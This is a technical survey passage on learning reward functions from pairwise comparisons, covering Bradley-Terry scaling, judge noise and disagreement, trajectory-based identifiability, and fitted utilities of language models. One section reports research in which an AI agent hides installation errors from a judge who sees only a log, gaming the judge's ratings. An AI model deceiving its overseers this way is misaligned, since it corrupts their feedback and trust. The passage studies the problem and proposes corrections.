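Careless mistakes distort large gaps in the opposite direction. Suppose a judge accidentally picks the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, even in the clearest cases. The judge then picks the better answer at most 95 per cent of the time, so the fitted gap never exceeds ln(19), or about 2.9, however much better that answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Under this assumption, a judge who otherwise always picked the better answer would be right 95 per cent of the time, so a frequency of 95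 per cent implies an infinite gap. A small change in the assumed error rate, from zero to 5 per cent, can therefore change the estimated gap from 2.9 to infinity.

### Disagreement between judges

Most datasets pool the choices of many people. According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model then assumes that each answer has one true utility, which each judge sees with a personal bias. A judge always picks the answer that looks better to them, so the same judge would make the same choice again. The model also assumes that the difference between a judge's biases for two answers follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt, pair and judge. In this account, all the choice noise comes from drawing a different judge each time.

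Disagreement between judges produces a small gap between the rewards fitted to two answers. If 60 per cent of judges prefer A and 40 per cent prefer B, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether the judges barely distinguish the answers or the two groups hold strong and opposite views, as they might about answers to a political question.

Even the sign of the gap between two scores can be misleading. Suppose 60 per cent of people value A 1 unit more than B, while the other 40 per cent value B 10 units more than A. On average, people value B 3.4 units more, but the reward model scores A higher because most people prefer it. Using the fitted score avoids the need for a common unit across people, but it still involves a choice about whose preferences count and by how much.

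Lambert lists whether labelers' disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open problems. The question affects a lot of data. When Whitfill and Slocum had several labelers judge a small shared set of answers, the labelers agreed only about 67 per cent of the time.

### A free constant for every prompt

The likelihood depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to every score for only one prompt leaves the predictions unchanged, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, if judges compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

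These constants are harmless for choosing between language models, because users supply the prompts and the constants add the same amount to every model's average reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove the general result. Two reward functions r and r' rank all possible models the same way if and only if

r(x, y) = a × r'(x, y) + b(x)

where a is positive and the same for every prompt, while b may differ from prompt to prompt. The gaps must have a common unit across prompts, but the zero points can vary. The Bradley-Terry model provides a common unit by assuming the same amount of noise everywhere.

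The constants matter when someone uses scores to compare answers to different prompts, for instance to find a system's worst answers or decide whether an answer is good enough to send. One way to determine them is to ask judges to compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this with simulated judges and obtained better reward models, mainly because two answers to the same prompt are often too similar for a comparison to be informative. Their judge was a reward model, which already had a score for every answer, but a person may have no stable view on whether a good poem is better than a correct program.

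### What the scores mean when the model is false

Training still produces scores if the Bradley-Terry model is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what these scores represent in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*. They start from the actual probability that one answer beats another in the data, without assuming that underlying scores determine it. They prove that maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood is equivalent to minimizing the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ.

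The fitted gaps can therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose answer A is better than B, B is better than C, and a judge picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time in each of the three pairs. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these frequencies, because 73 per cent corresponds to a gap of 1, and two gaps of 1 would require the judge to pick A over C 88 per cent of the time. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit makes both gaps about 0.68 and puts B halfway between C and A. If the pair A and B appears ten times as often as each of the others, the best fit makes the gap between A and B 0.95 and the gap between B and C 0.57. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, B is then at 0.38, although the judge's behaviour hasn't changed.

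Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the model is exactly right. If a dataset is built by drawing winners from one source and losers independently from another, then the score of an answer is

r(x, y) = ln(p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x))

where p₊ and p₋ are the chances that the two sources produce the answer. Developers can create such data without a judge, by pairing the output of a good generator with the output of a bad one. An answer that the good generator produces ten times as often as the bad one gets a score of ln(10), or 2.3. The Bradley-Terry model fits these data perfectly, but the gaps describe the two generators and need not match how much anyone values the answers.

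### The unit and the reference policy

The unit of the reward scale matters in reinforcement learning because developers usually weigh the reward against a penalty. A language model's policy π(y|x) is the probability with which it gives each answer y to prompt x. To prevent the model from drifting too far, developers penalize it for leaving a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. For each prompt, they maximize

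average r(x, y) - β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution is the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r, which gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z, and put the result into the quantity being maximized. The terms with π_ref cancel and leave

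β ln Z(x) - β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

The reward appears in the solution only as r/β, so doubling r has the same effect as halving β. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 1, then with β at 1 the trained policy gives the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time. Doubling all the scores or halving β raises this to 88 per cent. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the trained policy, since Z(x) absorbs it.

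Even when the unit and the order of the answers are fixed, B's reward affects the trained policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, A has a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and β is 0.25. If B's reward is 0.8, the trained policy gives A 68 per cent of the time and B 31 per cent. If B's reward is 0.5, it gives A 87 per cent of the time and B 12 per cent.

Because preference data measure reward in units of choice noise, developers often rescale the scores before using them. Christiano and colleagues gave the rewards an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation, noting that the comparisons did not determine the rewards' zero point. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, rescales separately for each prompt. According to *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts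 the average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation.

Standardizing scores within each group of answers removes the free constant but also the common unit. Two answers with scores of 100 and 0 become 1 and -1, and so do two answers with scores of 0.2 and 0. A dangerous error and a clumsy phrase then have equal weight in the update, even if the reward model measured both gaps correctly.

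### Whether order is enough

A system that generates many answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score needs only a correct ranking. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model has to recover the true reward only up to an order-preserving transformation, which makes the Bradley-Terry model one option among several. As an alternative, they propose an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison, with the log-odds of winning as the score.

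The experiments compared the classifiers with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets and up to 40,000 comparisons per run. Existing reward models replaced human judges, with added noise that made between 5 and 38 per cent of the labels wrong. Each newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and the original reward model scored that answer. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model, except when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. These results support using the classifiers to pick answers. They cannot show that the gaps between scores are unimportant for other uses, because distorting the gaps does not change which answer to a prompt scores highest.

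Choi and colleagues extend the argument to reinforcement learning. They consider the gaps between reward model scores too noisy and poorly calibrated to use, so they replace each prompt's scores with evenly spaced ranks, from 2 for the best answer to -2 for the worst. Scores of 100, 80 and 0 become 2, 0 and -2, as do scores of 100, 10 and 0. In experiments on summarization and conversation with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training with ranks led to higher rewards than GRPO and usually to better ratings from an AI judge. In one summarization experiment, the rank-trained model matched GRPO's final reward on new prompts after 100 steps and won 52 per cent of comparisons with GRPO's final model.

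Some of the speed may come from a larger random part in each update. Choi and colleagues calculate that, with the eight answers per prompt they used, its mean square is about 1.7 times as large with ranks as with GRPO. They link these larger updates to faster movement away from the reference policy. The experiment also compares ranks with GRPO's rescaled scores, which had already lost the common unit across prompts, so it provides little evidence about what accurate gaps in a common unit would achieve.

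Whitfill and Slocum reach the opposite conclusion for a different task, choosing the best model that training can produce. Suppose only two models are available. Model 1 gives the better answer to one prompt, model 2 gives the better answer to another, and they are otherwise identical. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while another cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Both developers rank the answers to each prompt the same way, so they would supply the same ordinal data. Any algorithm that uses only these data must select the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

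The proof assumes that the judge's choices contain no noise. If choices are noisy and the Bradley-Terry condition holds, repeated comparisons reveal the gaps, and the two developers' data differ. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets rarely repeat a comparison and that the condition is implausible. They also show that the conflict between prompts occurs in practice. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model by treating β ln(π/π_ref) as the reward. The average fit improved during training, but the fit got worse for 27 of the 100 test comparisons they tracked.

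To measure the gaps directly, Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, who judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The labelers picked the better answer and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the other one. For some pairs, they instead stated the size of the improvement relative to a reference improvement. Stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking a winner. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to put the labelers on a common scale, and assumed that every additional dollar is worth the same to a labeler.

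The Bradley-Terry model restricts how choices about the same pair vary, but it allows any distribution of gaps across different pairs. Their observation that the stated amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would is therefore a weak argument against the model. Their prediction test is more informative. A version of DPO trained on the stated amounts predicted new amounts with a mean squared error 56 per cent lower than ordinary DPO did. The test gives the version trained on amounts an advantage, but it still shows that the labelers' amounts follow a pattern that the fitted Bradley-Terry gaps miss.

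In the most direct experiment, labelers chose which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed on only three prompts. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on amounts favoured the preferred model 92 per cent of the time. In a larger simulation, where a reward model supplied the true gaps, training on gaps achieved a 50 per cent higher average reward.

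With the labelers' data and a full training run, the gains were smaller. The two methods favoured the better answer about equally often, in 51.6 per cent of cases with amounts and 51.1 per cent without. With cases weighted by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. Ordinary DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7 to 55.6 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent. The results depended heavily on β. At 0.01, the unweighted figures were 65 per cent with amounts and 50 per cent without, while at 0.25 both were 34 per cent.

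Ranking answers correctly is enough for picking one answer from several to the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues' experiments support their claim for that task. It is not enough for training a single model that must give up quality on some prompts to gain it on others, which is the task in Whitfill and Slocum's proof. Training with a penalty for departing from the reference policy requires the differences in reward between answers even for a single prompt, because they determine how often the model gives each answer. An agent that chooses between risky actions also needs these differences, measured on the scale that governs its choices between lotteries. The amounts people say they would pay for a sure improvement do not necessarily give that scale. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work infer cardinal ratings from lottery choices, which would bring the standard gamble into language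 model training.

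## Recovering rewards from comparisons of behaviour over time

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people compared video clips that each covered many steps of behaviour. The learning system needed a reward for every step, so it had to work out how much each step contributed to the judgement of a whole clip. Comparing clips can provide more information than comparing single outcomes, because clips can repeat and combine the same steps. It also raises a new problem, because a judge may be thinking about what will happen after the clips end.

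### Trajectories, returns and potential shaping

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and a fragment is a finite piece of one. The reward function R gives a number R(s, a, s') to each step from state s through action a to state s'. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + ...

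The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and three steps bring rewards of 0, 0 and 10, the return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

Potential shaping is a change to the rewards that leaves the ranking of policies intact. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, with zero for states that end the task, and replaces R by

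R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Suppose a robot goes from a hall through a corridor to a room, where the task ends. The first step earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 10, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9 the return is 9. Now suppose the corridor has a potential of 5 and the other states have 0. The first step earns 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the second earns 10 - 5 = 5. The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is still 9. Judging by these rewards, reaching the corridor now looks almost as valuable as reaching the room, although the robot has no new reason to go there.

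In general, the potentials of all the states along the way cancel, and the return changes only by -Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The policy can't affect where it starts, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, whatever the probabilities of moving from one state to another. If all starting states have the same potential k, every trajectory's return also shifts by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues call this case k-initial potential shaping.

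### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse and colleagues work out how much of the reward function a developer could recover from unlimited data if judges compare behaviour by its return. "Noisy" in the table means logistic noise with a known spread, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Full trajectories begin in a starting state and are never cut short.

| Data | What remains open in the reward function |
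|---|---|
| Noisy choices between fragments | Nothing |
| Noisy choices between full trajectories | k-initial potential shaping |
| Noiseless choices between fragments | At least the unit; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zero at zero |
| Noiseless choices between full trajectories | At least the unit and k-initial potential shaping, possibly more |
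| Preferences over lotteries of full trajectories | The unit and k-initial potential shaping |

In every row, the rewards for steps that never occur in the compared behaviour also remain open.

The last row follows from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, with returns as utilities. Preferences over lotteries determine the returns up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all returns by a positive constant multiplies the rewards by the same constant, and adding a constant to all returns is the same as k-initial potential shaping. In the first row, the rewards are determined exactly because the spread of the noise is known, which sets the unit, and because judges can compare a step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero.

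Noisy choices and choices between lotteries provide cardinal information about returns, as they do about single outcomes, because the data depend on how far apart the returns are. A noiseless choice between two returns shows only which is higher. Imperfect judges can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this requires the noise to have exactly the assumed form and the judges to repeat every comparison many times.

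Noiseless choices between fragments can still give some information about the size of the gaps between rewards. If a judge prefers one step of A to two steps of B, then A is worth more than (1 + γ) times B. How much a developer can learn this way depends on which fragments the environment allows.

### Perfect answers and the wrong policy

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which flawless answers lead to the wrong behaviour. An agent can play safe and receive 0, or take a risk with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The risk is worth 0.5 × 11 - 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. The judges see the results and always prefer a win to the safe result and the safe result to a loss.

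A reward function with 9 for a win, 0 for the safe result and -10 for a loss fits all these choices. But it gives the gamble an expected reward of -0.5, so an agent that learns from it will always choose the safe option.

In principle, logistic noise in judges' choices would distinguish the two reward functions. With a spread of 1, judges would mistakenly prefer the safe result to a win about once in 60,000 choices if a win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Few datasets could show this difference. A lottery question needs far less data, because a judge's choice between the safe result and an even chance of a win or a loss immediately shows whether a win is worth more than 10.

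The same error can occur without any randomness, because returns are sums. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly, for a reward of −10, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps gives −4 and worse if each gives −6. The direct exit is the worst single step in both cases, so noiseless comparisons of single steps give the same results in both. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a task with this problem for any fixed fragment length.

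Even the zero point can matter when the agent affects how long a task lasts. If every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. This change does not affect comparisons between fragments of equal length, with or without noise, because both totals rise by the same amount. In Knox and colleagues' experiments, this ambiguity led to very poor policies unless they added a correction. Comparisons between fragments of different lengths would remove the ambiguity.

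People may not judge clips by total reward in the first place. In one pair of clips, a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total so far, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second. They propose that judges compare regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones:

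regret = sum over steps of V\*(s) - Q\*(s, a)

V\*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy. In the example with the risky action, judges who compare regret prefer the risk to playing safe if a win is worth 11, even when they see the risk end in a loss, but prefer playing safe if a win is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that such choices always identify the best policies, even when the choices contain no noise. They also found that regret predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than total reward did.

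Knowing the best policy does not determine the reward scale. At even odds, the risk is the better action whether a win is worth 11 or 20, so noiseless judges who compare regret give the same answers for either value. If the chance of winning falls to 40 per cent, the risk is worth -1.6 with the first value and 2 with the second. Regret also depends on the judge's probabilities, since a judge who misjudges the odds may be wrong about which action is best.

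### Separating goals from beliefs about the future

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) uses an example to show a weakness of the regret model. A judge wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of -1. The judge compares a clip of one step to the left with a clip of two steps towards the treasure. A judge who thinks the left side is a dead end prefers the second clip, but one who believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers the first. If that belief is wrong and the developer assumes it is right, the developer will infer a large reward for moving left.

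In their alternative, the judge scores a clip by its bootstrapped return:

r(s₀, a₀) + ... + r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}) + V(s_T)

The rewards r represent the judge's goals. V(s_T) is the judge's estimate of the reward that will follow the clip's last state, and it may be wrong. The mistaken belief about the grid therefore raises V at the left edge but doesn't change r.

If two clips end in the same state, V cancels and the choice between them depends only on r. We can then use long clips to measure the relative sizes of the differences between rewards. Suppose A, B and C are three kinds of step with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. The judge compares ten steps of B, worth 8 in total, with ten steps divided between A and C. The judge prefers B to a mixture of seven A and three C, is indifferent at eight and two, and prefers the mixture at nine and one. The share of A at the point of indifference is B's reward,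 0.8. This is the standard gamble with shares of time in place of probabilities. Clips of ten steps determine B's reward to within about 0.1, and clips of a hundred steps to within about 0.01.

Marklund and Van Roy use mixtures like this to prove that any two reward functions that fit all of a judge's choices differ at most by a positive affine transformation. The judge only has to pick the preferred clip more than half the time, and the proof needs neither stated probabilities nor a particular form of noise.

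Comparing behaviour over time requires other assumptions instead. Rewards must add up, so that ten steps of B are worth exactly ten times one step, even if the repetition is tedious. The judge must also rank lotteries by their expected total reward, which Marklund and Van Roy adopt as an axiom. The cautious agent from the earlier sections could violate it. If that agent adds up felt values over time, comparing clips gives B a value of 0.5, while the standard gamble gives 0.8. A second axiom requires the judge to believe that the events in a clip do not affect how often each state occurs in the distant future, which excludes irreversible disasters. The clips in the proof also combine steps freely, so a judge may have to compare sequences that could never happen.

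Shorter clips are enough if the choices have logistic noise. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two judges who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. The judges made different choices, but both sets of data led to the same reward function. About 15,000 choices reduced the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning took longer when V was large compared with the rewards, and comparing clips that ended in the same state helped most in those cases.

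Ignoring V can reverse the order of two rewards even when the judge's beliefs are correct. Suppose one clip shows an action that brings a reward of 0 and leads to a state the judge values at 1, while another shows an action that brings 0.5 and leads to a state valued at -1. The judge adds reward and value, scores the clips at 1 and -0.5, and prefers the first. If the data contain many such pairs, a developer who considers only the rewards within each clip will conclude that the first action has the higher reward. In chess, this mistake could make capturing the opponent's queen a goal in itself, when the judge only wanted to win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice, with both realized and anticipated rewards.

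### Judges who see only part of the behaviour

A judge may also be uncertain about what happened during the clip. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI agent installs software while the judge sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may have skipped it, or the installation may have failed and the agent hid the error.

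Suppose the judge values skipping the program at 0, a visible failure at -5 and a hidden failure at -6. If the judge thinks a silent log has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a failure, the log is a gamble at the judge's own odds, worth 0.1 × (-6) = -0.6. A standard reward model scores the behaviour by how its log looks, so it places the hidden failure 4.4 points above the visible one, although a judge who knew the facts would place it 1 point below.

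Lang and colleagues prove that when the policy that looks best to the judge is not the best policy, it makes the judge overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifices reward to keep the judge from underestimating them, or both. An agent might sacrifice reward in this way by filling the log with details that the judge would rather not read.

A developer who knows the judge's beliefs can correct for them, at least in part. Let M be a table of these beliefs, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible trajectory, and let G be the list of the trajectories' returns. Each entry of MG is the return that the judge expects after one observation. The judge's noisy choices determine MG up to a constant. If D is a list of changes to the returns with MD = 0, then G and G + D produce the same choices. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of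 all such D that some reward function could produce by adding up rewards over the steps.

In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of 6 without suppression and 4 with it give an average of 5. Values of 0 without suppression and 10 with it give the same average, but would reward the agent for suppressing errors. No number of comparisons can rule out the second pair. Potential shaping is a less serious problem because it never changes which policy is best.

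The ambiguity is zero in a second example, where the agent can choose a detailed log. There, step rewards could not produce any D that the judge's choices would miss, so the choices fix the returns up to a constant. Lang and colleagues also prove that, in such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered returns.

They tested the correction with simulated judges in four versions of these examples. The standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it three times. One of the three successes was luck, because the judge's choices did not rule out reward functions with a different best policy.

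Few judges could hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that judges think in terms of a few features instead. The true return is a weighted sum of a behaviour's features, and the judge's rating applies the same weights to the features the judge believes it has. The developer knows these beliefs but not the weights. The ambiguity disappears exactly when any change in the weights that leaves every rating unchanged also leaves every true return unchanged. This holds if the true features of every possible behaviour are a linear combination of the features the judge perceives in the examples.

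One of their cases concerns stories for a child named Alice. The features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, with unknown weights w₁ to w₄. Alice rates four stories at -3, 1, 0 and 4, which gives four equations:

w₁ + w₄ = -3

w₂ + w₄ = 1

w₃ + w₄ = 0

3w₂ + 2w₄ = 4

The only solution is -2, 2, 1 and -1. Alice likes non-linear and scary stories and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. The developer can now predict her rating of any story with known features.

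In another case, a judge rates four pieces of code and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Because the judge sees no flaws, the ratings contain no information about the weight of security flaws, and a reward function that favours them fits the ratings perfectly. Adding one example in which the judge notices a flaw is enough to determine all the weights. This works even if the judge still misreads the earlier example, provided that the developer knows about the mistake.

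Alice's ratings are already cardinal, so this method corrects for beliefs and doesn't have to find the sizes of the gaps. Lang and Forré treat choices separately. Their method also needs information about the judge's beliefs, because choices alone generally can't reveal both beliefs and values. They suggest using the internal features of large AI models to build a broad belief model that includes the judge's as a special case, but have not tested this.

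### How many comparisons are necessary

The results on identification assume unlimited data. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how many comparisons a developer needs to find the compatible rewards, which are all the reward functions that agree with the judge's choices on every pair of trajectories. Their tasks have S states, A actions and H stages, with separate rewards for each stage.

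With noiseless judges, a developer who picks all the questions in advance may need H × SA(SA - 1)/2 comparisons, one for every pair of state-action combinations at every stage. A developer who picks each question after seeing the previous answers needs on the order of H × SA × log₂(SA), as in sorting a list. For one stage with 100 combinations, that is 4,950 comparisons versus about 660. In the worst case, leaving out a single necessary comparison makes the error in the reward function as large as the whole range of possible rewards.

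If judges could report the exact probability of each choice under the Bradley-Terry model, 99 questions would be enough for the same stage. Their answers would also determine the gaps between the rewards, whereas the thousands of noiseless answers would determine only the order of the rewards.

Real judges give one noisy answer at a time, so the developer has to repeat questions to estimate the probabilities. Drago and colleagues give a method for which the number of answers grows at most in proportion to

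S⁴A⁴H / (ε²V²)

apart from logarithmic factors. Here ε is the permitted error and V is the smallest value of p(1 - p) among the comparisons used, where p is the chance that the judge prefers the first option. V is largest, at 0.25, when all the choices are close to even. If one comparison has p = 0.99, V falls to about 0.01 and the bound becomes roughly 640 times as large. The best set of questions therefore puts the combinations in order of reward and compares each with the next. The developer doesn't know this order at first, so the method starts with all pairs and gradually drops those that are too one-sided. Drago and colleagues see the advantage of mild preferences as a possible drawback of the Bradley-Terry model, because one would expect clear preferences to say more about what a person wants.

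The bound is a guarantee for difficult cases and is a poor guide to typical ones. For 100 state-action combinations, S⁴A⁴ alone is 100 million, while Marklund and Van Roy's simulation used 15,000 choices to place 25 states on a scale. Both methods assume that the developer can show the judge any sequence of steps, including ones that would be hard to produce in the real environment.

### Training judges to follow the model

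When a preference model doesn't match how people choose, developers usually change the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose. They taught participants a delivery game in which a vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, then asked them to compare short routes.

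In the first experiment, some people saw each route's total reward and others saw its regret, with about 40 people in each group. Each group's choices fitted the corresponding model better than the choices of a control group that saw neither number. Developers could not normally show people these numbers, because they don't know the rewards. So in the second experiment, people learned to work out total reward or regret themselves, then judged 50 pairs of routes without seeing the numbers. With ten people per group, both kinds of training again brought choices closer to the intended model. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models and settings.

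In the third experiment, people trained on the delivery game and were then tested on a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in total reward carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and the regret group reported more trouble concentrating. That group also had less room to improve, since untrained people already followed regret more closely than trained people followed total reward.

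A judge who considers only total reward ignores what happens afterwards, so beliefs about the future don't affect the choices. This should make the rewards easier to recover, but in the second experiment the reward functions learned from these judges led to comparatively poor behaviour. Training people to judge by regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than no training did. All the participants had learned the game's rewards beforehand, so the researchers could check their answers. The experiments therefore show that people can apply a rule to rewards they have been given, but they don't show whether people could apply it as faithfully to their own goals.

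## Language models asked to choose between outcomes and lotteries

Researchers also use these methods to measure the preferences of language models. They ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, collect thousands of answers and fit a scale to them. This scale describes the choices that the language model makes after training, while a reward model's scores describe the judges' preferences. A developer could therefore know every score the reward model gives and still not know what the trained model would choose.

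### Fitting a scale to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They presented pairs of them to 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. Each question asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times per order, and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

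They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It resembles the Bradley-Terry model but uses normal (Gaussian) noise instead of logistic noise. The utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The agent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) - μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

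Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50 per cent, 1 into 84 per cent and 2 into 98 per cent. The means form the scale. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can represent outcomes that are hard to compare with others. In Savage's example, the pony would have a large variance and the two bicycles small ones.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs with similar fitted means and few earlier comparisons. As in Drago and colleagues' method, nearly even choices are the most informative.

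Larger models gave more decisive and more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately for larger models. However, this accuracy measures only how often the outcome with the higher mean utility is the one the model usually picks. High accuracy is therefore evidence for the ranking of outcomes, but the sizes of the gaps between their utilities need a separate test.

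### Comparing the scale from noise with the scale from risk

Mazeika and colleagues used lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing, to test whether a model maximizes expected utility. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices, as they did for any other outcome, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility, calculated from the fitted utilities of its prizes. The two are equal if the model maximizes expected utility on the fitted scale.

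The comparison shows whether choice noise and risk lead to the same scale. Suppose the fit assigns utilities of 1 to A, 0.5 to B, 0 to C, and 0.5 to a lottery with a 0.8 chance of A and a 0.2 chance of C. The lottery's expected utility is 0.8, so the error is 0.3. Because the lottery and B have the same fitted utility, the model is indifferent between them, and a standard gamble would put B at 0.8. The cautious agent from the earlier sections could produce this result.

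Mazeika and colleagues found that the average error was smaller in more capable models, measuring capability by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The same trend appeared for events without stated probabilities, such as when they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with the average over individual candidates. For these events, the correlation between MMLU accuracy and the error was -0.68, so capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in the error between models. The correlation doesn't show how close the two scales get as models improve.

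The test is harder to interpret when the probabilities are unstated, because the average must be weighted by the model's own probabilities. Suppose the party has two possible candidates, with utilities of 1 and 0, and the model gives the party's victory a utility of 0.6. The model is consistent if it assigns the first candidate a 60 per cent chance of being the winner, given that the party wins. A researcher who puts the chance at 50 per cent would record an error of 0.1. If the researcher instead picked the probability that gave the best fit, any utility between 0 and 1 would pass, so the test is informative only if the probabilities come from a source other than the utilities.

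Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted scale to calculate points of indifference. They described the utility of saving N lives in a country by the curve

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and looked for numbers of lives in two countries with equal utility. By this calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued about ten American lives as much as one Japanese life.

The logarithm makes such exchange rates very sensitive to small errors. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ - b₂)/a), so an error of 0.7a in the difference between b₁ and b₂ doubles or halves it. The question also presents the options as observations about the world and asks which implied state is better, so an answer may partly reflect what those observations suggest about conditions in each country. The exchange rate is therefore weak evidence of how the model would allocate medical aid.

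For money, the researchers offered the model a choice between $1,000 immediately and a different amount after a delay of up to 60 months. They estimated the point of indifference as the delayed amount at which the model's choice switched. This compares the two options directly, so it doesn't need a utility curve fitted to other outcomes.

### When position decides the answer

A model's answer can depend on the order of the options. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" whichever outcome is listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Critics object that the fitted utilities may then reflect a habit of choosing one letter rather than a preference between outcomes. If a model answers "A" in both orders, each outcome wins once, and the fit treats the two as equally good.

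Mazeika and colleagues reply that this treatment is correct. They think a model that has to choose expresses indifference by giving the same letter in both orders. They found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting new choices, across a wide range of models. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both orders.

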